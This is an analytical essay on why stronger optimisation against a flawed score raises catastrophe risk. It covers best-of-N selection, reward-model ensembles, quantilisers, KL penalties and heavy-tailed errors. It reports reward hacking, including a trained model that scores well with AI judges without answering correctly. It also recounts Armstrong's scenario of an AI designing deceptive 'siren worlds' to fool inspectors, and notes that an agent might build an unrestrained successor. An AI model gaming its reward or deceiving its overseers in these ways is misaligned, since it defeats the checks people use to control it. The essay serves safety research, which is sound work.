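Multi-start lets every local search finish, whereas a restart abandons a run after some time and begins again with fresh randomness. Restarts help when some runs take far longer than others. Suppose a program finishes in one second half the time and otherwise takes 10,000 seconds. A single run takes about 5,000 seconds on average. Restarting it after each second without a result cuts the average to two seconds.

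This requires knowing when to give up. In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman published a schedule for users who know nothing about the running times. The runs have lengths 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in whatever unit of time the user chooses. Each doubling of the length is about half as common. In the example, with a unit of one second, the schedule takes about 2.2 seconds on average. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), which applies the idea to robots, recounts the general result that if the best possible schedule takes an expected time T, this one takes at most a constant multiple of T log T. Without knowledge of the running times, no schedule can improve on that by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

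The result applies to programs that always return a correct answer but take an unpredictable amount of time. A robot path planner can be one of these, because it can check each path for collisions before returning it. If a program instead stops at the first option with a high enough L, restarts will find such an option sooner, whether or not it lies in H.

Optimisation often has no clear stopping point, so users must decide which runs to continue. A bet-and-run strategy makes several short runs and continues only the one with the highest score. *Theoretical results on bet-and-run as an initialisation strategy* (Lissovoi, Sudholt and colleagues, 2017) reports that the best version in one earlier comparison made 40 runs, each with 1% of the time budget, and spent the remaining 60% continuing the highest-scoring run.

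They also analyse an objective on which this kind of selection can backfire. Its inputs are strings of 100 binary digits. A string with more than 50 ones scores the number of ones it contains, and every other string scores 75. The local search flips one random digit at a time and rejects any change that lowers the score. It can usually climb to the maximum of 100 from a string with more than 50 ones, but it can never escape from the other strings, because moving to a string with 51 ones would lower the score from 75 to 51.

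A single run reaches the maximum about 42% of the time. If the user draws ten starting points and continues only from the one with the highest score, success falls to about 0.04%, because the ten almost always include a string that scores 75, which is higher than the promising ones score at the start. If all ten runs continue for 300 steps before the user chooses, success rises to 99.6%, because the good runs have climbed past 75 by then. Lissovoi and colleagues prove a general version of this result for long strings, where the number of runs needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length.

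More starts made the result worse when the user chose between them using a misleading score. Longer runs solved the problem because the early score was misleading only about the final score, which was what the user wanted. When L is misleading about U, the final score is also wrong, and longer runs don't correct it.

### Where the hazard ranks

A hazardous region can be tiny while the basin that leads to it is much larger. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 10^9 plans are catastrophic, so a random draw has a 0.0001% chance of being catastrophic. If climbing L leads to those 1,000 from a million starting plans in all, a local search from a random start has a 0.1% chance of ending in catastrophe. Climbing therefore makes catastrophe 1,000 times as likely, even before any selection between runs.

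Now let p be this 0.1%, and let the engineers make N independent runs and keep the one with the highest score. If the catastrophic plans have the lowest score of any local optimum, the engineers keep one only when every run ends in H. The risk is

p^N

which is already one in a million with two runs. If the catastrophic plans score highest, the engineers keep one whenever any run ends in H. The risk is then 1 − (1 − p)^N, as with best-of-N in the billion-plan example, and 1,000 runs raise it from 0.1% to 63%.

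Both are special cases of one formula. Let a be the probability that a run ends with a lower score than the catastrophic plans. The engineers keep a catastrophic plan exactly when no run beats it and at least one run reaches it, which has probability

(a + p)^N − a^N

The table gives results for three positions in the ranking. In the middle one, 1% of runs end at something that scores higher than the catastrophic plans.

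| Runs | Catastrophic plans score lowest | 1% of runs score higher | Catastrophic plans score highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.0001% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | negligible | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 100 | negligible | 3.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | negligible | 0.003% | 63.2% |

In the middle column, the risk rises to about 3.5% and then falls almost to zero as the number of runs increases, because a large enough set of runs nearly always includes one of the better-scoring safe results. An engineer who measured the risk at only 1, 10 and 100 runs would wrongly conclude that more repetition is always worse. The middle and right-hand columns are almost identical up to ten runs, but with enough runs catastrophe becomes very unlikely in the middle column and probable in the right-hand one.

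The right-hand column uses the same calculation that justifies multi-start. The chance of missing the global optimum is (1 − q)^N, so more starts help if the optimum is safe and do harm if it lies in H. While the risk is small, the right-hand column stays close to the limit for best-of-N selection, which can multiply the risk by at most N. If the engineers picked one of the 1,000 runs at random, the risk would stay at 0.1%, but they would lose the benefit of the search.

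Whether repetition helps therefore depends on how L ranks the hazard, and the scores do not show which results are hazardous. Some hazards probably rank low. A plan that fails because the local search stopped halfway may be both dangerous and poorly scored, and a few more runs will remove it. The electricity-grid agent is the opposite case, because its dangerous changes produce the high score.

### Retraining as a restart

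Training a neural network is also a search. Its starting point depends on a random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Training again with a new seed is a restart, and training several networks and keeping the best is a form of multi-start. Here the options are settings of the weights, and L is the score the engineers use to compare the trained networks.

If one seed in 1,000 leads to a dangerous network, the table applies unchanged. A network that is dangerous because its training failed will usually score badly, and a second run will replace it, but one that has learned to exploit a flaw in the score may rank first. Developers can seldom afford many runs of a large model, which limits how much repetition raises the risk. Five runs raise it from 0.1% to at most 0.5%.

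Engineers may also retrain because a network failed a safety test, and keep going until one passes. Let d be the share of training runs that produce a dangerous network and m the share of dangerous networks that pass the test, and suppose that every safe network passes. The chance that the network they finally accept is dangerous is

dm / (dm + 1 − d)

If 1% of runs produce a dangerous network and the test misses 10% of those, the risk falls from 1% to 0.1%. If 99% of runs produce a dangerous network, the same test leaves a risk of 91%, and the engineers need about nine attempts on average to get a network that passes. Further retraining cannot lower this risk, because the formula does not contain the number of attempts.

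New seeds help when a failure is specific to one run, but much less when it comes from the training data or the score, which every run shares. In the red-door mazes of Hubinger and colleagues, for example, some seeds may happen to produce the right goal, but we cannot tell which ones from their scores on those mazes.

### Keeping all the models

Instead of choosing one retrained reward model, engineers can combine the scores of several in an ensemble to try to change where dangerous answers rank. If four models overrate a dangerous answer but a fifth gives it a very low score, taking the lowest of the five scores moves the answer from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom. More search then doesn't increase the risk of selecting that answer.

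The method depends on the models making different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch and then made five reward models from each, using a different seed every time. They did this for several model sizes and tasks. The 25 largest reward models for summaries had 3 billion parameters each and were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, at 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each chose the best of 64 summaries, they agreed only 43% of the time if they came from the same original language model, and 26% of the time if they did not. Reward models with similar average accuracy can therefore disagree about which outputs score highest, and those are the outputs an optimiser will select.

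There are three common ways to combine the scores. The mean is the simplest, but one member that wildly overrates an answer can still carry it to the top. The worst-member rule takes the lowest score, so it prevents overrating as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer. A third rule takes the mean and subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance between members. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that such rules are limits or approximations of a single expression for scoring under uncertainty. One formula that behaves this way is

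−(1/t) × ln(average of e^(−t × score))

The rule gives the mean score when t is close to zero and the lowest score when t is very large. For small t, the result is approximately the mean minus t/2 times the variance. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing how much weight to give the most pessimistic member.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, obtained the most encouraging results. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as U and trained ensembles of five much smaller models, differing only in their seeds, to predict its preferences. They selected the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and checked the winner against the large model. In one version, they reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

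Compared with the average result for a single model, the ensembles improved final performance by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the members' scores still led to overoptimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while the true reward falls. The worst-member rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation in best-of-N selection. When Coste and colleagues used the ensembles for reinforcement learning, these two rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced performance.

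Their design favoured ensembles in one respect. It treated the large model's preferences as correct by definition, whereas human raters can all share a bias that every ensemble member then learns. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and found smaller gains. The next table gives the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the selected answer higher than an unselected one.

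| Score used for selection | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same original language model, worst member | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Same original language model, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Different original language models, worst member | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Different original language models, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Repeating the compute-intensive first stage of training gave better results than repeating only the last stage. Averaging the members' scores did slightly better here than using the lowest score. This is unsurprising when the measure is average quality, because the lowest-score rule also rejects good answers that a single member scores badly. Losing a point or two could be worthwhile if it avoided rare disasters, but neither experiment measured how often the selected answers were catastrophic.

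Stronger optimisation still lowered scores when several reward models were averaged, though by less than with a single model. In reinforcement learning on summaries with the smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues strengthened optimisation by reducing the penalty for moving away from the original model from 0.03 to 0.01. The larger model's average score for the results fell from −0.46 to −1.78 when a single reward model guided the training, and from −0.34 to −0.82 with the mean of five reward models built from different language models.

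### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined what the trained systems wrote. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data contained lists. After training on the ensemble's score, about 50% of answers did. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passages they copied from the source. When the score rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All members of the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these changes, so combining their scores did not prevent them.

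A little algebra shows why. Write the score that member i gives to an option x as

L_i(x) = U(x) + c(x) + d_i(x)

where c is the error common to all members and d_i is the error peculiar to member i. The difference between two members' scores is d_i − d_j, and c has cancelled out. An option with a huge common error can therefore produce perfect agreement. Averaging more members shrinks the d terms but leaves c in place, and taking the lowest score leaves it in place as well. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about panels of AI judges, where disagreement carries information about the errors of individual judges but none about an error they all share.

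If each member's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error for k members is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With a correlation of 0.5, five members reduce the variance by 40%, and an unlimited number would reduce it by only 50%.

The error the models share is likely to be largest where a strong optimiser goes. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well close to the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate it far from the training data. There, models with the same design and training data may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

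The theorems that favour ensembles concern only the part of the error that varies between members. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close to the true reward on average over the original model's outputs, the gains from optimising it carry over to the true reward. It then derives how quickly the average of reward models from separate training runs converges, but such an average converges to the mean over all possible training runs, which is U + c in the notation above. Closeness on average over the original outputs is also a weak test for an error that affects one output in a million. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) builds the worst-member rule into a training method with a proof, and it treats each member as an independent estimate of the true reward.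 That is reasonable for errors from limited data, but not for a bias that all the raters share.

Using different models as judges did not avoid the problem in one experiment, even though such models need not share a seed or a training run. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems, using other models' judgements of its answers as the reward. The reward rose more smoothly with several judges than with one. Accuracy improved at first, but as training continued it fell while the judges' combined reward kept rising, as had happened with a single judge. The trained model had apparently found ways to score well with all the judges at once without answering correctly.

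Engineers could try to measure the overlap between judges before relying on them, but measuring the correlation between each pair is not enough. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a result by Chen that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all of them fail together. For example, suppose each of three judges is wrong half the time and any two of them make their errors independently. If the third judge is wrong only when exactly one of the other two is wrong, the three are never all wrong at once. If the third is wrong only when the other two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong a quarter of the time. The pairwise correlations are zero in both scenarios, but the worst-member rule would catch every overrated answer in the first and miss a quarter of all cases in the second.

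## Searching less hard: satisficing, quantilisation and penalties

Engineers who cannot correct the ranking can weaken the search instead, hoping that only a strong search would select options in H. Some methods limit how much more likely any single option can become. Others limit only an average, so a rare catastrophe can become the most likely outcome.

### Siren worlds

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong described a thought experiment about an AI that secretly wants to do harm. Its operators allow it only to design possible future worlds, which people inspect before choosing one. The AI will design a siren world, which looks irresistible on inspection but hides terrible suffering among the many details the inspectors can't check.

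If siren worlds are possible, a search through every possible future for the one that most impresses the inspectors will find them, even if the AI isn't malicious. If the winning world hides no suffering, it is still likely to be what Armstrong called a marketing world, in which everything serves to make a good impression. Extra inspections only change what that world has to look like. Suppose one superintelligence looks after people who are independently happy, while another controls a population of convincing puppets. On any scale of happiness that both of them know in advance, the puppets will probably score higher, because their controller can make them do whatever the scale rewards.

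One of Armstrong's remedies is satisficing, which means choosing something good enough instead of the best. The search sets a standard for an acceptable world and picks at random among the worlds that meet it. A reader suggested a simple version that accepts the first world to meet the standard. Another remedy is to examine a limited number of worlds and take the best. Armstrong also proposed considering only the futures that could follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions. There are 2^25 of these, or about 34 million, which is probably too few to include a marketing world unless one of the decisions puts in charge an AI that is itself trying to impress the inspectors.

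In the discussion that followed, Armstrong gave an example in which one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. If the search draws worlds at random and keeps the one that most impresses the inspectors, the number of draws determines both risks:

| Worlds drawn | Chance of finding no acceptable world | Chance of finding a siren or marketing world |
|---|---|---|
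| 10^99 | 90% | 10^-21 |
| 10^101 | 0.005% | 10^-19 |
| 10^102 | 4 × 10^-44 | 10^-18 |
| 10^120 | negligible | 63% |

A wide range of search sizes is safe, but accepting the first world that passes is safer. The probability that this world is a siren or marketing world is 10^-120 / 10^-100 = 10^-20, a hundred times lower than when choosing the best of 10^102 worlds. Armstrong agreed that this rule works better. However, the frequencies are invented, and if dangerous worlds were more common than acceptable ones, no search size would be safe.

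Some readers objected that the argument doesn't show that weaker selection improves the proportion of good outcomes. The highest-scoring world probably isn't the best one, but it need not be worse than a random acceptable world. If L and U were unrelated among acceptable worlds, the top scorer would be as good on average as any other, and it should be better than that because people designed L to track U. Armstrong replied that getting a high score uses up resources. If people want apples and the score counts bananas, the world with the most bananas probably contains no apples.

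The objection is logically correct, and the earlier example of randomly placed errors supports it. Armstrong's reply supplies the missing premise, which is plausible when the score leaves out something that competes with what it includes.

One of the objectors also noticed that restricting the search to realistic futures is another way of bringing in human values. A future is more likely if people would work towards it, so a random draw from likely futures is already better than a random draw from possible ones. Satisficing is therefore only as safe as the distribution the options come from. It also has to require that the plan be drawn at random, because an agent free to choose any acceptable plan might seek unusual control over the world, like the agent that wants exactly 15 widgets.

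### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this idea into a definition with a provable bound. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the work with the example of a system that is told to win money on the stock market and maximises its winnings even if this causes a crash.

Taylor's alternative, the quantiliser, ranks the options by L, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a share q of the base distribution, and draws one at random in proportion to its base probability. If an option straddles the cut-off, the quantiliser counts only the part of that option's probability that fits. It samples from the whole base distribution when q = 1 and becomes a maximiser as q approaches zero.

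An option with base probability p(x) has probability p(x)/q if it is in the top share and zero if it is not, so no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Adding up over all the options in H gives

chance of a catastrophe ≤ ε/q

With ε = 10^-6 and q = 1%, the chance is at most 10^-4. The bound holds for every L and every H, so nobody needs to know which options are hazardous or where they rank.

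The billion plans reach this limit exactly. The top 1% consists of ten million plans, including all 1,000 catastrophic ones, so the quantiliser returns a catastrophic plan once in 10,000 runs. The other plans in the top 1% have true values from 0.892 to 0.9, with an average of about 0.896, compared with 0.9 for the best plan and 0 for the plan a maximiser would choose.

The same reasoning makes average error useful again. Suppose L overrates options by δ on average under the base distribution. The quantiliser can multiply this average by at most 1/q, so

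average true value ≥ average score in the top share − δ/q

For the billion plans, δ is 10^-6 and the loss from errors is guaranteed to be at most 10^-4, but the same average error gives no guarantee for a maximiser.

No other rule with this protection gives a better average score. If a rule makes some option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, it breaks the bound when all the hidden harm is in that option. A rule that respects this limit does best by multiplying the probabilities of the highest-scoring options by 1/q until the total reaches one, as the quantiliser does.

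When q is not too small, an engineer can build a quantiliser by sampling, for example by drawing 1,000 plans and picking one of the top ten at random. On average the draws contain 1,000ε hazardous plans, each with at most a one-in-ten chance of selection, so the risk is at most 100ε. Best-of-N with N = 100 has the same bound, since its density ratio never exceeds N. Applied to the billion plans, it gives the same risk of 10^-4 and a slightly lower average true value of 0.892. Keeping N fixed and modest therefore already limits the danger, which comes from letting N grow.

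### One decision or many

An agent that acts repeatedly could apply the quantiliser at each of T steps. If each step carries a separate risk, the total is at most T × ε/q. But some catastrophes need a particular sequence of actions. Each step can make its part of the sequence 1/q times as likely, so the whole sequence can become (1/q)^T times as likely. With q = 1%, three steps give a factor of a million, so a sequence with a base probability of 10^-6 has no useful bound.

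For example, suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and its base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. A quantiliser with q = 50% can at most double the probability of each trade, but that is enough to raise it from one half to one. Over a million trades, the quantiliser could therefore write any program of that length with certainty, including a dangerous AI.

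Quantilising the whole plan once avoids this, because the factor is then 1/q for the entire sequence. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to multi-step decision problems with finitely many states. It assumes an unknown cost whose average under a reference distribution is at most 1, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. Quantilising in such problems is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation, but engineers still have to list the states, which is impossible for most real environments.

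Everitt and colleagues derived a related bound for their agent that picks at random among high-scoring states. Suppose 1,000 states meet an observed-reward threshold of 0.8, and at most ten of them are corrupt. Even if the corrupt states have a true reward of zero, the average true reward is at least 0.8 × 990/1,000 = 0.792, so regret is at most 0.208 per step. This assumes that the agent can collect reward by staying where it is. In many environments it would have to travel between high-reward states and spend only a small fraction of its time in them, which makes the bound much weaker. A high threshold can also exclude uncorrupted states, because tampering with a sensor may produce far more observed reward than any of them. The agent must then accept less observed reward so that the draw includes enough uncorrupted states.

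### A limit on an average

Developers of language models usually restrain training differently, with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken over the outputs of the trained model. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The trained model tries to maximise

average score − β × KL divergence

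where a larger β means a stronger penalty. *GARDO* (2025), which applies this method to image generators, recalls that the best possible result gives each option x a probability proportional to p(x) × e^(L(x)/β). If two images were equally likely at first and their scores differ by 1, a penalty with β = 0.05 makes the higher-scoring one e^20, or nearly 500 million, times as likely as the other.

This is the exponential optimiser from the earlier table of optimising power, with k = 1/β. When β = 0.01 and it is applied to the billion plans, it returns a catastrophic one 64% of the time, despite the penalty.

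A strict cap on KL divergence doesn't prevent this either. To raise the probability of H from ε to p as cheaply as possible, an optimiser multiplies the probability of every option in H by p/ε and of every other option by (1 − p)/(1 − ε). The KL divergence is then

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

With ε = 10^-6, setting this equal to 10 nats gives p of about 76%. A quantiliser's KL divergence is exactly ln(1/q), because every option it might choose has the same density ratio. We can therefore compare the two limits at equal divergence.

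| KL divergence in nats | Highest risk that a KL cap allows | Highest risk with a quantiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |

The difference arises because an average can be small even when one value in it is extreme. Making a one-in-a-million event happen 1% of the time multiplies its probability by 10,000, but the logarithm of 10,000 is only 9.2, and it has a weight of only 1% in the average. The table gives the worst case, in which the optimiser uses its whole allowance on H. An optimiser would do that only if the options in H outscored all others by enough to justify it.

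### Heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that how far the score can rise for a given divergence depends on how quickly very high scores become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, and a light tail otherwise. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

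Their first theorem states that if scores under the base distribution have a heavy tail, some other distribution has an average score as high as we like and a KL divergence as small as we like. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, where c is the desired gain. Those scores are all above t, so they add at least c to the average. The cost in KL divergence is about

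(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / P(score > t)]

which falls to zero as t grows, because the logarithm grows more slowly than t when the tail is heavy.

Suppose scores exceed t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1, so that the average is 1.5. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% lifts the average to about 16.5, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Raising the chance of a score above a million from 10^-18 to one in 100,000 gives the same average with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. With a light tail such as e^(−t), the same kind of change requires about ten nats however high the threshold. The second theorem shows more generally that, with a light tail, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average score, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the limit does.

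The third theorem applies the result to a language model, which writes one token at a time and receives a score for the finished answer. Kwa and colleagues reweight whole answers by their scores, then work out the token probabilities that would produce those answers. If errors give the reward a heavy tail but true value has a light one, some trained models have enormous average rewards, almost no KL divergence and practically no gain in true value. They call this failure to gain true value catastrophic Goodhart, which does not by itself imply that any output lies in H.

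The fourth theorem is more encouraging. If L = U + error, the two parts are independent and light-tailed, and true value U has no upper bound, then weakening the penalty makes average true value grow without bound. The published proof is unconvincing because its last step assumes that the limit in question is infinite. But a direct argument works when both tails are thinner than every exponential. The penalised optimum multiplies probabilities by e^(L/β), which equals e^(U/β) × e^(error/β). Since U and the error are independent, the error factor doesn't affect the distribution of U, and the U factor pushes U upwards as β falls. For example, if U and the error are normally distributed with variances 1 and 4, a penalty of β = 0.5 raises the average score by 10, of which 2 is true value and 8 is error.

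To test whether KL divergence itself caused the problem, Kwa and colleagues then studied random selection among all options that score above a threshold t. This is satisficing, and also quantilisation with a q that shrinks as t rises. Their fifth theorem shows that if the error has a sufficiently heavy tail and is independent of a true value with a lighter tail, the average true value returns to its base level as t rises. Nearly all the options that pass a very high threshold do so because of one enormous error. If the true value U is normal with variance 1 and the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, the average true value is about 0.3 at a threshold of 10, 0.03 at 100 and 0.003 at 1,000. The sixth theorem shows that if the error is independent and has very thin tails, the average true value instead grows without limit.

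To find out which case applies to real reward models, they tested one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and had a chat model write 16,000 short texts for Starling to score. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the written texts both looked approximately normal, which implies light tails. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

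Random samples contain few extreme scores, so they also used a gradient-based search to construct sequences with unusually high ones. The best sequence was so improbable under the chat model that producing it just 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of divergence from that model, while raising the average reward by only 0.026. Choosing among the top-scoring ordinary outputs would raise the average reward far more for the same divergence.

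This is reasonable evidence that those two models had light tails over the range tested, but weak evidence about a one-in-a-million hazard, which 16,000 samples will usually miss. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. It also measured the reward rather than the error, although Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed reward usually means a light-tailed error.

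Independence is the more doubtful assumption, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to fail in practice. Earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true reward fell under strong optimisation, which should not happen if errors are both light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors depend on true value.

They illustrate how much this matters with an example in which the true value, U, is normally distributed. The score equals U plus a normal error of variance 4 when U lies between −1 and 1, and equals U elsewhere. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the options that pass stops improving. They give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because options at the top of the band need the smallest errors to pass. Moving the band to between −6 and −5 makes the result worse. At high enough thresholds, nearly every option that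 passes has a true value close to −5, even though all the errors have light tails and average zero.

Light tails therefore do not rule out hazards. A maximum score removes heavy tails altogether, but hazards can remain, as they do among the billion plans, which all score between 0 and 1. Capping the reward can also introduce a new error. For example, an agent that trades shares would have no reason to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

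### Pessimism about untested options

A quantiliser treats every option in the top share alike, regardless of how much evidence supports its score. Pessimistic methods lower an option's score when the data leaves that score uncertain. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) trains a policy to do as well as possible against the least favourable reward function. It selects that function from a given class, penalising those that fit the human comparisons badly.

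Suppose two reward functions fit the data equally well. Both give a familiar answer 3 points, but one gives a strange answer 10 points and the other gives it −5. The pessimistic policy chooses the familiar answer because its worst-case score is 3, compared with −5 for the strange one. As more comparisons arrive, the penalty for a bad fit carries more weight and fewer functions remain plausible.

The proof requires the true reward function to be in the class and the data to cover whatever good policy the result is compared with. Like an ensemble, the game does not protect against a misjudgement that all the human raters share.

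Collecting more labels would reduce the doubt, but there is a limit to how quickly sampling can do this. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers a learned reward with K separate groups of bad outputs. Finding them all takes on the order of K log K labels, even if every draw lands on a bad output, because later draws keep returning to groups already found. With 1,000 groups and 1,865 draws that all land on bad outputs, about 155 groups remain unlabelled on average. Sampling from an ordinary distribution would take far longer, because most draws would land on harmless outputs.

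*GARDO* points out that the exponential formula does harm only when the score ranks two options in the wrong order, and proposes applying the penalty only where it is needed instead of equally to every output. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) bounds the error in estimating the density ratio, which is how often a trained agent visits each state relative to a reference agent. A limit on this ratio gives no protection if engineers measure the ratio wrongly, though a bound on the average error could still miss a large mistake about one rare state.

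### An agent in golden handcuffs

Pessimism can also make an agent hand over control. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that maximises reward but defers to a trusted mentor (a person or another AI system) in unprecedented situations. The design builds on AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer program could describe and gives shorter programs more weight.

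The real rewards all lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible to receive a terrible reward of −R. After a long run of good rewards, it can gain little more but could still lose a lot. At each step it calculates the expected value of following its own plan, and if this is −1 or lower, a mentor acts instead. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so the agent can learn from them.

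The safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognise from the record of what has happened so far. Some of the environments the agent considers behave exactly like the real one until E first occurs, then pay −R for ever. No past observation counts against them, because E has never happened. If such environments have probability p once E occurs, the expected value is at most

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−R) = 1 − (R + 1)p

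This is −1 or lower whenever p is at least 2/(R + 1). With R = 2,000, a probability of 0.1% is enough. An event that a short program can describe has a higher p, so Ebtekar and Cohen can prove that if

R ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

the agent's own plan never includes an action that triggers E before a mentor has done so. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. Nobody has to write this program or even think of the event beforehand. That is a real advantage over a certificate, which requires a specification of the hazard.

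They also prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost every step, and that mentors intervene for safety only a limited number of times on average. The bound on those interventions is

R/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where γ measures how much the agent values future rewards and w is the weight it initially gives to the true environment. Unfortunately, R appears in both results. Covering an event that takes 100 bits to describe requires an R of at least 10^30, even if we ignore C, and the bound then allows more than 10^30 interventions. The actual number might be far lower, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

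Learning from mentors is also slow. Under the proof's schedule with γ = 0.99, mentors are still in control roughly 70% of the time after a million steps and 26% after a billion.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several limits. No computer can run the agent exactly. The agent avoids beneficial novelty as well as harmful novelty, so it could not reach an outcome that requires outperforming every mentor. The mentors must never cause the catastrophe, even when they take over in a situation that the agent has created. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor could be powerless to stop it. The theorem covers only actions that are recognisable as E when the agent takes them. If an ordinary-looking action has an unforeseen catastrophic effect, the mentor takes over only afterwards.

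### Where to stop

Each of these methods has a setting (q, N, β or R) that determines how hard the system searches. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance where the dangerous range begins, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. They rely on work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, who studied how a score relates to the true goal among the top-scoring share α of models. As α shrinks, the outcome depends mainly on whether the true goal or the error has the heavier tail. If the true goal does, optimisation remains useful. As the error's tail gets heavier, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, and in some cases the true goal falls without limit.

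Choosing between these cases requires knowing the tail of the error. Maier and colleagues conclude that nobody can know this tail, because nobody can write down the true goal. They consider the harmful case a plausible default, because the error can grow in any of the many directions that the score leaves unconstrained. They recommend stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or limiting the model's capacity.

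Their argument that the breaking point is hard to locate is sound. A system can improve steadily in every test and then fail at the next increase in search, as in the five-output example where eight draws were best. The claim that harm is the default has less support. The theorems cover particular families of distributions, and the reward-model measurements by Kwa and colleagues point towards light tails, though they cannot settle the question. In practice, a designer who cannot locate the breaking point also cannot tell whether a given stopping point comes before it.

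A limit on the density ratio partly avoids that difficulty. An engineer who knows that ε is at most 10^-6 and accepts a risk of 10^-4 can set q to 1% without knowing anything about tails or breaking points. But the engineer now has to know ε. If its true value is 10^-3, the same quantiliser may cause a catastrophe 10% of the time.

A quantiliser's safety therefore depends heavily on its base distribution. In *When to use quantilization*, Ryan Carey proposes basing it on human demonstrations, assuming that people rarely commit the failures they forget to mention in the reward. This is sensible for familiar tasks, but less safe for harm that people routinely cause without noticing, which a quantiliser could make up to 1/q times as common.

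Ordinary human actions might have large good and bad effects on the distant future that cancel out on average. A quantiliser could preserve or increase the bad effects without keeping the good ones that offset them. A quantiliser also has very little room to improve on human behaviour if its model of that behaviour is extremely accurate. If the model predicts one action with 99.9% probability, a quantiliser with q = 1% must choose that action at least 90% of the time.

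The other main drawback is lost performance. Suppose people steer a robot by joystick to make coffee and succeed half the time. A quantiliser with q = 25% that ranks successes above failures will always succeed, and the risk of any accident will be at most four times the base risk. But if people would succeed only once in a million attempts, q would have to be about 10^-6 to make success likely, and the guarantee against a one-in-a-million hazard would disappear. A quantiliser can make any plan, brilliant or terrible, at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the method works only when good options are much more common than hazardous ones under that distribution, as in Armstrong's example.

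For hard tasks, engineers would also need a way to produce such rare plans without drawing millions of samples. The reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a "practical buildable design", and a comment in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought says that training one is an open problem. Best-of-N with a small N is easy to build, but it gives useful protection only if engineers have good evidence that the untuned model rarely produces anything in H.

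## What clean tests can and cannot establish

A quantiliser keeps the risk of catastrophe low if ε, the rate of catastrophic outputs in the base distribution, is low, but engineers first have to find out what ε is. The obvious way is to draw many outputs from the base distribution and check each one for catastrophe. The best possible result is a clean test, one that finds no catastrophes. The case for searching less hard depends on a clean test being able to establish that ε is low enough to keep the risk low, which people who favour proofs doubt.

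### The rule of three

As in the best-of-N example, the chance that n independent draws are all clean is

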